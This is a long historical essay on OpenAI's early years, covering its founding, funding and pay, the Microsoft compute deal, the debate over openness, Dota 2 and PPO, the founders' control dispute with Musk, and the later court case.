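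By 20 November the board had shrunk from five members to three: Musk, Altman and Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet and was then at Google. They would later elect two outsiders. Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, and planned to mention it in the researchers' contracts. Musk wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator. He thought that paying people a non-profit salary along with Y Combinator stock would muddle their incentives, and that an ordinary company with "a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better.

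OpenAI (2024) published that last remark under the title "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit", and PBS reported that OpenAI's lawyer questioned Musk about his 2015 emails at the trial in 2026. According to Emirates 24|7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and arrived at an open-source non-profit. But Altman had proposed a non-profit in his first message, and Greg Brockman, another founder, credited him with the idea in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. OpenAI also reads too much into the November email. Musk was commenting on a pay arrangement, his alternative still included a non-profit, and three weeks later he became co-chair of one.

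OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December as a non-profit research company that would try to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Musk were its co-chairs. Sutskever was research director, and Brockman, who had just left the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. The seven other founding members included Andrej Karpathy, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, and Yoshua Bengio was one of the advisers. OpenAI promised that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and that it would share any patents with the world. In a draft three days earlier, Musk had admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, but the published version replaced this with an admission that the work was difficult.

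### How far fear of DeepMind drove the founders

Musk testified at the trial that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than about AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he added that Google then had all the money, computers and talent. The general fear of Google is well documented, but the story of the insult fits the dates less well. The New York Times (2023) places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2015. His birthday is in late June, and by then Altman had already proposed a laboratory to get ahead of Google.

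In an email on the morning of the launch, Altman said he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day to kill the project, and that its staff were cornering people at NIPS, the field's main conference. In February 2016, shortly after DeepMind published its first AlphaGo paper, Musk wrote that its chance of creating a "deep mind" within two or three years was probably above 10%. Three days later he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". DeepMind's founders would hardly have accepted that description. They had taken money from Musk and had made Google promise an ethics board. Musk objected mainly to the prospect of one company owning the resulting AI.

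The researchers seem to have been less afraid of Google. Sutskever had just worked with DeepMind on AlphaGo, and Schulman had a job offer from it. Brockman told Stratechery that Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence had drawn him to the subject, and that he had run a reading group on the long-term future of AI at Stripe. He met Altman after Stripe's chief executive suggested asking Altman for advice, hoping Altman would persuade him to stay. In November 2015 Brockman told Musk that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and to turn the conversation towards humanity winning rather than a particular company. Fear of Google explains why Altman and Musk started when they did and were willing to pay so much, but it is a weaker explanation of why the scientists joined.

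Altman's first email also does not show that a second laboratory would make AI safer. Even if nobody can stop AI from being built, a second laboratory helps only if it is more careful than Google and the competition does not make both of them hurry. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* disputed the second assumption, arguing that a credible close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it was on its own. The founders' published emails from 2015 contain no answer to this objection.

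### The billion-dollar pledge

Brockman and Altman had first planned to raise $100 million. In November 2015 Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment. He promised to cover whatever the other donors did not provide. OpenAI announced that its funders had committed $1 billion, and added that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. The funders were Altman, Brockman, Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Y Combinator's Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys, and Y Combinator's research arm.

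The $1 billion figure was mainly for recruiting. Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, and anyone thinking of leaving Google would want to know whether a charity would still exist in five years. OpenAI did not yet need close to that much. Fifty people at $300,000 each would cost $15 million a year, so even $100 million would have paid them for more than six years, excluding computing costs.

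TechStory, citing tax filings, put total donations to the non-profit from its start through 2021 at $133.2 million, about 13% of the amount pledged. Y Combinator's research arm gave nothing. Altman lent $3.75 million and later forgave the loan. In 2021 the non-profit received $3,066, because by then investors were putting money into OpenAI's commercial company.

Musk's share of the funding has been disputed, but he and Altman gave similar figures in court, where they were on opposing sides. Musk wrote in 2023 that he had donated $100 million. In court he put it at $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), and argued that his reputation and ideas had also been worth a lot. Altman testified that Musk had supplied 28% of the non-profit's funding from 2015 to 2020, as California Insider reported.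 This roughly matches Musk's figure, since $38 million is 28.5% of a $133.2 million total. OpenAI (2024) had earlier given a similar split, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

Musk had guaranteed, in one line of an email, to cover what the other funders failed to give, but he did not. He has said that he was losing confidence in OpenAI's leaders by 2017, when the founders were arguing over who would control a planned for-profit company. The announcement did not say when or how much each funder would pay. OpenAI accurately warned that it would spend little at first, but a reader in 2015 would still have assumed that the billion dollars was there to be spent later.

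### What OpenAI paid, and what others offered

OpenAI at first offered its founding staff $175,000 a year each, plus 0.25% of every batch of start-ups that Y Combinator funded while they worked there. The day after the launch, it raised each salary by $100,000 in response to the threat from DeepMind and asked each of them to promise to ignore counteroffers. New recruits in early 2016 got $175,000 and a yearly bonus of $125,000, which they could take as stock in Y Combinator or in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Depending on a performance review, the bonus could fall to zero or rise well above $125,000.

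Brockman told Musk that nobody could sell the Y Combinator stock for about eight years, so he took 20% off its value for each year. Since 0.8 to the eighth power is about 0.17, shares that might eventually be worth $750,000 counted as $125,000. He preferred to show recruits the larger number, and admitted that the stock was hard to value exactly.

The same message, in *OpenAI Email Archives*, lists what he knew of the competition in February 2016.

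| Person | Rival pay |
|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 a year in total from DeepMind; he thought he could get $300,000 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million a year from Facebook, a verbal offer |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year at Google |
| People Apple was trying to hire | $550,000 in cash, presumably with stock on top |

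OpenAI could ask most people to earn less than they might elsewhere. Zaremba's salary was less than a quarter of what Facebook had offered, though Schulman's was higher than the one figure Brockman had for DeepMind. Brockman listed himself, Sutskever and Trevor Blackwell as exceptions to the flat pay scale. OpenAI's 2016 tax return, which the New York Times reported on in 2018, put Sutskever's pay at more than $1.9 million, something like the market price for the researcher OpenAI most wanted.

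Altman told Musk on launch day that the staff felt great and were saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. He had reason to sound cheerful when writing to the main donor, but some of the staff had certainly turned down a lot of money. At OpenAI they could publish freely, work with a small group of very good colleagues, and hold stock that might become valuable. Musk's involvement helped too. He offered to call anyone who was wavering, and Fortune (2023) reported that Altman later said Musk had been a "talent magnet" in the early days. At the trial Musk claimed he had played a central part in recruiting Sutskever, but Brockman gave a different account, according to Local News Matters. On the morning of the launch Musk was still asking whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and Altman confirmed that he had.

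Some candidates still hesitated over money. Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about such a large pay cut, and Goodfellow wanted to be sure he could buy a house near San Francisco. OpenAI may also have lost an intern because it paid $9,000 a month, while Google's package came to about $11,000. Brockman asked whether to keep the offers as they were. Musk told him to raise them and do whatever it took, saying that without the best people, OpenAI would lose to DeepMind. Tulloch stayed at Facebook, while Goodfellow joined OpenAI the following month and returned to Google about a year later.

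### Discounted computing from Amazon and Microsoft

OpenAI also needed computing power, and cloud companies were willing to supply it cheaply, starting with Amazon. GeekWire, citing a Microsoft slide deck from the court filings, reported that OpenAI was getting $50 million of Amazon computing for $10 million, under a contract due for renewal in September 2016. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, approached Altman, and in late August Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a "$50 million compute donation" from Microsoft over three years.

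Under the draft terms that Altman forwarded on 16 September, Microsoft would provide computing with a list price of $60 million for $10 million, and OpenAI would owe the full $10 million even if it used less. OpenAI would also try Microsoft's deep-learning toolkit and two other products, give feedback on them, and "evangelize" them to other researchers. Altman and Nadella would announce the partnership together at a Microsoft conference.

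Musk replied that the terms made him feel nauseous. He was happy for Microsoft to donate spare computing time and for people to know about it, but he wanted no contract and no promotion. Altman said he had reacted the same way and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the promotional clause. He too had originally wanted only spare capacity, but his team needed to be sure the machines would be available when they wanted them. Four days later Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, reported a new offer of "a full $50m", with good-faith efforts at OpenAI's sole discretion, no evangelizing, and a right for either side to leave at any time. Musk accepted, provided that Microsoft did not use the deal in its active marketing. In November OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI would run most of its large experiments on Microsoft's cloud.

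In 2026 Nadella testified that the arrangement had been commercial from the beginning. Quartz (2026) reported that Microsoft had cut the price in the hope of promotional advantages, and The American Bazaar put its loss on OpenAI's discounted use at $15 million. Nadella was a defendant's witness in a case about whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable purpose, so it suited Microsoft to deny having made a gift. But the 2016 draft supports his account, since it lists marketing among Microsoft's goals. Within a year of its founding, OpenAI had accepted a large subsidy from one of Google's main competitors, although it had wanted to be free of financial obligations. It kept the right to end the arrangement but still needed computing power for its experiments.

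### Whether to share the science

Altman and Musk made their case for openness in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy on the day of the launch. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and said that it would be open source and usable by everyone instead of only by Google. Levy asked about the risk that a "Dr. Evil" could use it too. Altman answered that most people are good and together keep the bad ones in check, and that many AIs would likewise stop an occasional bad actor. He thought it would be far worse if one AI were vastly more powerful than everything else and then went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

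Six days later the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published the best-known reply, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagined idealists in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, but that destroys half the planet if the builder makes a mistake, and they send the instructions to every household. Alexander argued that Altman and Musk worried about who would use a superhuman AI and assumed that someone could control it. He thought the harder part was the control problem, which is how to get the first such AI to do what its makers wanted.

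He imagined a Dr. Good, who understands the danger and would spend years testing an AI before switching it on, and a Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral is faster because he skips the tests. Dr. Good's only hope is to gain a lead by having the best researchers. If he publishes his discoveries, Dr. Amoral can download them and start the machine while Dr. Good is still testing, so with full openness the most careless group capable of building an AI determines how soon one is switched on.

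The argument is strongest if AI improves very suddenly, in what Alexander and others call a "hard takeoff". He drew his evidence from evolution. Getting from cows to early humans with spears took about twenty million years, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands, apparently without any fundamentally new brain design. If a few basic principles are enough for an AI as clever as a cow, more hardware might be enough to make it far more intelligent, and there would be little time to correct mistakes or for rival AIs to balance one another. Alexander conceded that OpenAI's approach makes much more sense if progress is slow and control is easy. Even then he doubted that a monopoly would be so terrible, because governments break up companies that grow too powerful, and Microsoft's dominance in software had not lasted.

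In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) disagreed. He wanted public opinion to turn against large, secret AI projects, and he thought it mattered how much computing power lay behind the first human-level AI. If only a handful of organisations can afford the hardware, publishing the method does not enable a careless individual to build such a system, but it does help other rich organisations, some of which may also be careless.

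On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Alexander's essay to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever replied within the hour. He accepted that sharing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware if there was a hard takeoff and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. He therefore thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In the meantime, he thought sharing was "definitely the right strategy" for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email.

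Altman had already raised the question of what to keep back in June 2015, and he proposed a bylaw on dangerous technology three weeks before the launch. When he told Levy that any of OpenAI's work would be available to everyone, he was more absolute than he had been in his private plans. The launch statement circulated in two versions. The one on OpenAI's website reads that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", while *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) has "as is possible safely". OpenAI was more candid by March 2016. When a fact-checker from Wired asked whether it was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted an answer saying that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk later complained that OpenAI had abandoned openness, but he had agreed to both messages. Still, anyone who joined or praised OpenAI in December 2015 because of the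 Levy interview had good reason to expect more openness.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had influenced both sides, examined the question more systematically in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He judged that more openness would probably be good in the short term, since ideas are so easy to copy. But he was concerned about the final stage of a race, because if everyone has the same algorithms, the leaders will be close together. If a safety method needs six months of work after the rest of the system is ready, a team with a two-year lead can do that work and still finish first, while a team with a two-month lead would be overtaken. The same applies if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

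Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that one developer will capture all the benefits. But he doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check on people's behalf. He pointed out that competition among many humans had done little for the other human-like species that once shared the planet. Openness might also lead laboratories to build on the same code, so that a flaw in it would appear in all their systems. He favoured being open about safety techniques and goals, but saw less reason to publish everything about capabilities. Like Sutskever, he noticed that companies had a selfish reason to publish, because good researchers want to build a reputation and prefer employers who let them.

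Altman's position depended on AI improving gradually enough for many groups to keep up, and on each group being able to control its own system. It also depended on defence being about as easy as attack, since many well-meaning people cannot do much against a weapon that nobody can stop. Finally, groups had to be able to compete using published ideas alone. If hardware was scarce, giving away papers would leave power with whoever owned the most chips. Bostrom recognised this problem in 2016, and it turned out to be the most serious weakness in OpenAI's plan.

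Alexander's argument assumed that safety would take extra time and that careful developers would be ahead and would use their lead for testing. It did not strictly require a hard takeoff, since Bostrom's six-month delay causes trouble in any close race. Sutskever's compromise depended on OpenAI recognising when to stop sharing, before rivals had learned enough to continue on their own. It also left that decision to a laboratory that would benefit from secrecy. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, had raised a related objection in the week of the launch, when he asked who gets to define a good outcome for all (quoted in Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015).

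Researchers who worried about safety also disagreed with each other about openness. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, suggested asking which parts of AI research should be open and which closed, instead of arguing over openness as a whole. That position is still common. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), for example, proposes that developers decide how openly to release each model based on its assessed risks.

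### Gym, Universe and early habits

In its first year OpenAI looked more like a university department than a company with a plan. Researchers mostly chose their own projects and worked on them alone or in small groups. Engineers had the same standing as researchers, and both had the title "member of technical staff". This suited a field in which good ideas often failed for lack of good software. OpenAI encouraged people to publish but put little pressure on them to do so. Musk was more impatient, and in February 2016 he asked for a significant result within six to nine months to show that OpenAI was "for real".

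Sutskever thought a conventional success in that time was likely, but warned that anything that changed the field would take longer. He told Musk that AI still lacked key ideas, that top people produced them, and that large computing clusters were worth having but "play a less important role". If he was right, it made sense to spend most of the money on salaries and let talented people follow their interests.

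OpenAI's first widely used product was Gym, free software released in April 2016. OpenAI made it because reinforcement learning researchers were testing their programs on slightly different versions of the same tasks, so nobody could compare the results. Gym gave every task the same simple interface. The learning program sends an action, and Gym returns what the program can now observe, the reward, and whether the attempt is over. In one task, the program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and earns one point for every step the pole stays up. A researcher could switch from the pole to an Atari game or a simulated robot by changing little more than the task's name. Gym became a standard tool in universities and companies, including OpenAI's rivals, and is probably the best example of openness working as the founders had hoped.

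Universe, which followed in December 2016, was far more ambitious. Brockman told Stratechery that before the launch the founders had imagined training an AI to use a screen, keyboard and mouse, because such a system could in principle do anything a person does with a computer. Universe connected learning programs to more than a thousand games and web pages in this way. But ordinary software could not be sped up like a purpose-built simulator, so a program could not get years of practice in a day. With the methods of the time, programs learned too little from each hour of play, and OpenAI soon moved on. By Brockman's account, computer use became really useful only with the Astra model in 2026.

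## How the cost of computing changed OpenAI, 2017 to 2018

In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that large computing clusters helped but mattered less than ideas. By June 2017 he thought that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within a month or two. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces both messages. The founders had planned a charity that would compete to hire people, and they soon doubted that donors would also pay for the computers.

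### Why a large cluster became worth more

Sutskever made the argument on 12 June 2017, in the first fortnightly update for Musk. A laboratory can use a cluster to run many experiments at once or to run one large experiment fast. Until recently, only the first approach had worked well. A company with a thousand GPUs could try hundreds of ideas at once, while a university could try only a few. But each of the university's experiments could be as large as any of Google's. Sutskever thought that running more experiments was "not a great advantage", and that this was why academic groups had kept up.

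By 2017 several groups had learned to split a single experiment across hundreds of GPUs. Each GPU takes a share of the training examples and calculates how the weights should change. The system averages these changes, applies the result to every copy of the network, and repeats. Facebook had just trained a large ImageNet network on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency. Sutskever estimated that a cluster could now run an experiment a hundred times bigger than one machine could, in about the same time. The smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had therefore become 10 to 100 times larger.

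A month later, on 12 July, he explained why time mattered so much. He thought AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of what they were trying, and if it takes less, they use a bigger model. The speed of the cluster therefore limits how large a model anyone will seriously work on. He compared this to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

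In the same email, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. He believed that DeepMind gave each researcher 50 and had rented 5,000 more from Brain for AlphaGo. OpenAI had 600, the only one of these figures he could check. The others were guesses. They may have been informed, since he had worked at Google, but he was also asking his main donor for money, and a large gap helped his case.

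He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, and expected to pay at most $12 million for the hardware and $5–6 million to run it for a year. The hardware would have cost at most about $2,700 per extra GPU. At that price, the 100,000 GPUs Google Brain supposedly had would have cost about $270 million, roughly twice what OpenAI's non-profit received in donations from its founding through 2021.

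Sutskever also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". The start-up Cerebras was designing a chip that he thought was far better than Google's, and he hoped OpenAI could get exclusive access to it, perhaps through a merger. This conflicted with the founders' promise to spread AI widely, because exclusive access would keep the best chips from everyone else.

### Dota 2 and a method called PPO

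OpenAI's own evidence for all this came from Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other's base. In some respects, Dota 2 is much harder for a program than Go. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI's program acts roughly 20,000 times in that period, while a game of Go takes about 150 moves. Fog hides most of the map, and the program chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions at each step. These figures come from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019).

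The program learned mainly by self-play. It played 80% of its training games against its current self and the rest against older versions, for some variety. Sutskever found self-play "magical" because two equal opponents always challenge each other at the right level, however good they become.

The learning method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. DeepMind's Atari program had estimated the value of every action and picked the best. PPO instead directly adjusts the policy, which is the set of probabilities the network gives to the possible actions. After some play, it estimates an "advantage" *Â* for each action taken, which is how much better or worse the result was than the network had predicted. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative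 advantage less likely.

The difficulty is deciding how far to go. Experience is expensive, so researchers would like to learn from the same batch several times. But each pass pushes the policy further in the direction that the batch happened to favour, and it can easily go too far. A program that wins once after a reckless attack might learn to attack all the time, and then its next batch of experience would be worthless. PPO prevents this by limiting how much the policy gains from each change. Let *r* be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the average, over all the steps in the batch, of

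min( *r* · *Â*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *Â* ),

where "clip" replaces any *r* outside the range with the nearest end of it. With ε at 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose an action had a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of 2. Raising the probability to 0.12 makes *r* equal to 1.2 and the score 2.4. Raising it to 0.15 makes *r* equal to 1.5 and the unclipped score 3.0, but the clipped score is still 2.4, and the formula uses the smaller number. Going past 0.12 adds nothing to the score, so the network gets no reward for changing too much at once. Now suppose the advantage is −2 and an earlier update has wrongly raised the probability to 0.15. The unclipped score is −3.0 and the clipped score is −2.4, so the formula uses −3.0. The full penalty applies, so the network can always correct such a mistake.

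Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring random behaviour as 0 and the best result as 1. PPO averaged 0.82. The same method without the limit averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random. On 49 Atari games, PPO learned fastest in 30, although a more complicated method called ACER had the better final score in 28. PPO was attractive mainly because it needed only a few extra lines of code. DeepMind soon used a variant to teach simulated bodies to run over obstacles. Sutskever told Musk about DeepMind's use of it with some pride.

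OpenAI began with a simplified version of Dota 2 for one player on each side. Even with very small networks, each experiment took more than a thousand processor cores. In July 2017 the program beat OpenAI's best test player, who was among the top 30 in North America, but people could still beat it by "playing weirdly". A week later Sutskever wrote that this no longer worked. On 11 August the program beat the world's best players at the one-against-one game. Musk wrote that evening that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event".

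### OpenAI Five

The full five-against-five game took much longer. OpenAI trained its system, OpenAI Five, for a total of 180 days between 30 June 2018 and 22 April 2019. At its peak, training used 1,536 GPUs to update the network, more than twice as many as OpenAI had owned in July 2017, and other machines to play the games. The total computation was about 770 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 10^20 operations.

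On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to nil. OpenAI then let anyone play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though the human side abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Excluding those, it won 99.0%. Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 beat it at least once.

OpenAI Five played a simplified version of Dota 2, with 17 of the usual 117 characters. Hand-written rules decided which items to buy. The program received lists of numbers describing everything visible to its team, while a human has to click around the map to find the same information. It was rewarded for events such as collecting resources as well as for winning, and Berner and colleagues found these extra rewards important for successful training. AlphaZero had needed only the final result. OpenAI Five is strong evidence that a fairly simple method can master a very complicated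 game with enough compute, but it had considerable help from people who knew the game well.

Contrary to what many researchers expected, OpenAI's Dota 2 program did not need a separate system for long-term planning. An action in the game may bring a reward only several minutes later, and it was unclear whether PPO could connect the two. OpenAI measured the program's horizon as *H* = *T*/(1 − γ), where *T* is the game time between actions, 0.133 seconds, and γ is the discount on later rewards. A discount of 0.9993 gives a horizon of about three minutes. A trained program won more often when OpenAI lengthened its horizon to between six and twelve minutes.

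The experiments also qualify what Sutskever had written about large clusters. In OpenAI's small-scale tests, using eight times as much data for every update made early training about 2.5 times faster, so reaching the same level of skill took roughly three times as much compute. That suits a laboratory in a hurry but not one on a fixed budget. Training also depended on careful engineering, because learning slowed badly when the data came from a version of the network only a few minutes old, and using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed. OpenAI ended up using each piece about once, so it gained little from the reuse that PPO was designed to allow.

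OpenAI used much of the compute to work out how to build the system. The game's publisher repeatedly changed the rules, and OpenAI changed the network about once every two weeks. To avoid restarting training each time, the engineers transferred the old weights into the new network while preserving its behaviour, a procedure they called surgery. They later trained a new system from scratch with the final design. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original total, and the new system won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

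OpenAI ran its training system on the cloud of its main rival, Google. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft.

### Who would control the company

By the summer of 2017 the founders broadly agreed that a non-profit could not pay for the computing they needed. After meeting Musk on 13 July, Brockman wrote that Musk thought the non-profit structure "may not be the right one now". Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and suggested that it was another reason to change course. Brockman replied by proposing a non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at a later date, which he marked with question marks.

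The founders had much more trouble agreeing on who would be in charge. In late August Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, listed what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. They would accept Musk having near-full control at first if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. They insisted on an "ironclad" agreement that nobody would have absolute control of AGI, and wanted control of the company to be shared after two or three years. They also wanted to raise between $200 million and $1 billion, since the data centre alone might cost more than $100 million. Musk told Zilis that this was very annoying and that Brockman and Sutskever should go and start a company.

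The talks continued anyway. According to text messages between Zilis and Brockman in early September, Musk's minimum share was 50–60%. On 13 September Musk proposed a seven-member board, with four members appointed by him and the other three seats held by Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people. At sixteen, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes. But adding a member would require the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so any two of Musk's appointees could have stopped the board from expanding and left him with four votes out of seven. Musk may not have intended this, and he described board votes as rarely decisive. Two days later his wealth manager registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

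On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had nearly made a mistake, because the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this, they wrote, but he had shown during the negotiation how much control mattered to him. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, and so thought it was a bad idea to create a company in which Musk could do the same.

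The letter was also addressed to Altman. Sutskever and Brockman told him that they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of getting rich in two or three years had kept them from objecting earlier.

Musk answered nine minutes later that discussions were over. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until Brockman and Sutskever firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit. He also told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in both men, and took ten days off to decide whether he wanted to keep working with them.

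### The coin offering and the case for Tesla

Without a company, OpenAI had to find donors. In November Brockman estimated that it would need at most $150 million for 2018, and eventually $10 billion. According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained that he had supplied 70% of the cash when he had expected to be one donor among several, and predicted that anyone who saw the $10 billion figure would be scared off.

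The founders then considered an initial coin offering, in which OpenAI would aim to raise $10 billion by selling digital tokens to the public. Zilis later described it as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance". According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk at first supported the idea and told the others in mid-January 2018 that they had solved their long-term funding problem. Members of the safety team had many concerns when Altman consulted them. By 31 January Musk had rejected the offering, writing that it would cause a "massive loss of credibility" for everyone involved.

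Musk had just seen that Google was far ahead in a count of conference papers, and he told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He asked Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for him at Tesla, what to do.

Karpathy suspected that compute was necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient. He wrote that the main algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s and that progress had come from hardware, data and engineering. Anyone could copy a published algorithm almost immediately, but only the richest companies could run it at full scale. OpenAI might therefore be helping Google "for free" by publishing its research. He saw two ways to get more money. OpenAI could build its own product, but this would take years, distract from research and put it under pressure from investors. Alternatively, it could join Tesla, help the company produce a fully self-driving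 car within two or three years, and use the profits to pay for AGI. He saw no other option that might match Google's funding within a decade.

The first half of this argument was strong and followed from what Sutskever had written in July. The second half depended on a self-driving car that Tesla did not have by 2021. It suited Musk, who sent the argument to Sutskever and Brockman and commented that Karpathy was "exactly right". OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. Sutskever had also objected in September that Tesla's duty to its shareholders differed from OpenAI's mission.

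Brockman proposed a major expansion of OpenAI instead. He called the moral high ground its biggest tool and wrote that it should try its best to remain a non-profit, but he also reported that wealthy people were much keener to invest than to donate. Musk left the board on 20 February 2018. In public he cited a possible conflict with Tesla's work on AI. At a farewell meeting, he told staff that they should try to raise billions a year and that he would pursue AGI at Tesla. Within about a month, Altman was discussing an investment that would cap investors' returns, the idea behind the structure OpenAI adopted in 2019.

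### What each side says happened

Musk claims in court that he gave money to a charity and that Altman and Brockman turned it into a business behind his back. The Republic reports evidence that Musk suspected such a plan at the time and that Altman reassured him. Brockman's private notes from 6 November 2017 support part of Musk's account. He wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a type of for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He also wrote that if they promised to stay a non-profit and changed their minds three months later, "then it was a lie". He thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him.

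OpenAI replies that Musk wanted a for-profit company as much as anyone, and left because he could not control it. In 2026 it published notes of a September 2017 call in which Musk says he has to work out how to move from a non-profit to something "essentially philanthropic" that is legally a company. OpenAI says that Brockman struggled over whether to accept Musk's terms for continuing as a non-profit, and that neither he nor Sutskever ever accepted them. It also says that Musk wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. At the trial in May 2026, Brockman testified that Musk had stormed out of a 2017 meeting after the others refused him absolute control, and that he had thought Musk was going to hit him (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

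The court did not settle which account was right. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring and called the question of whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust "a toss-up". She also noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). In May 2026, the jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

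The messages from 2017 fit OpenAI's account of the summer better than Musk's. He helped plan a company, asked for most of its shares and had one registered. His complaint is more convincing for the autumn, when the others told him through Zilis that they were happy to continue as a non-profit, while Brockman wrote privately that he and Sutskever wanted something else. But in March and April 2018, years before Musk sued, Zilis told him about the plan for capped returns.

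### "AI and compute"

On 16 May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and compute*, which measured the growth in computing that had caused these problems. It estimated how many operations had gone into training well-known systems since 2012. AlexNet, for example, trained for five and a half days on two GPUs, each capable of 0.00158 petaflop/s, at about a third of their full speed, which gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Counting the operations in the network directly gives 0.0054. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

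AlphaGo Zero, in late 2017, used 300,000 times as much computing as AlexNet. By the best fit to the data, the amount doubled every 3.4 months. That is an increase of between 11 and 12 times a year, which OpenAI rounded to "roughly a factor of 10 each year". The growth came mostly from researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, and less from faster chips.

OpenAI concluded that nobody should be confident that the trend would stop soon, and that people should prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018. It conceded that many important results still needed only modest compute. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Ben Garfinkel pointed out that the same data could also suggest that progress would slow. If six years of progress had taken 300,000 times more compute, progress was very expensive and might slow once nobody could pay for the next increase.

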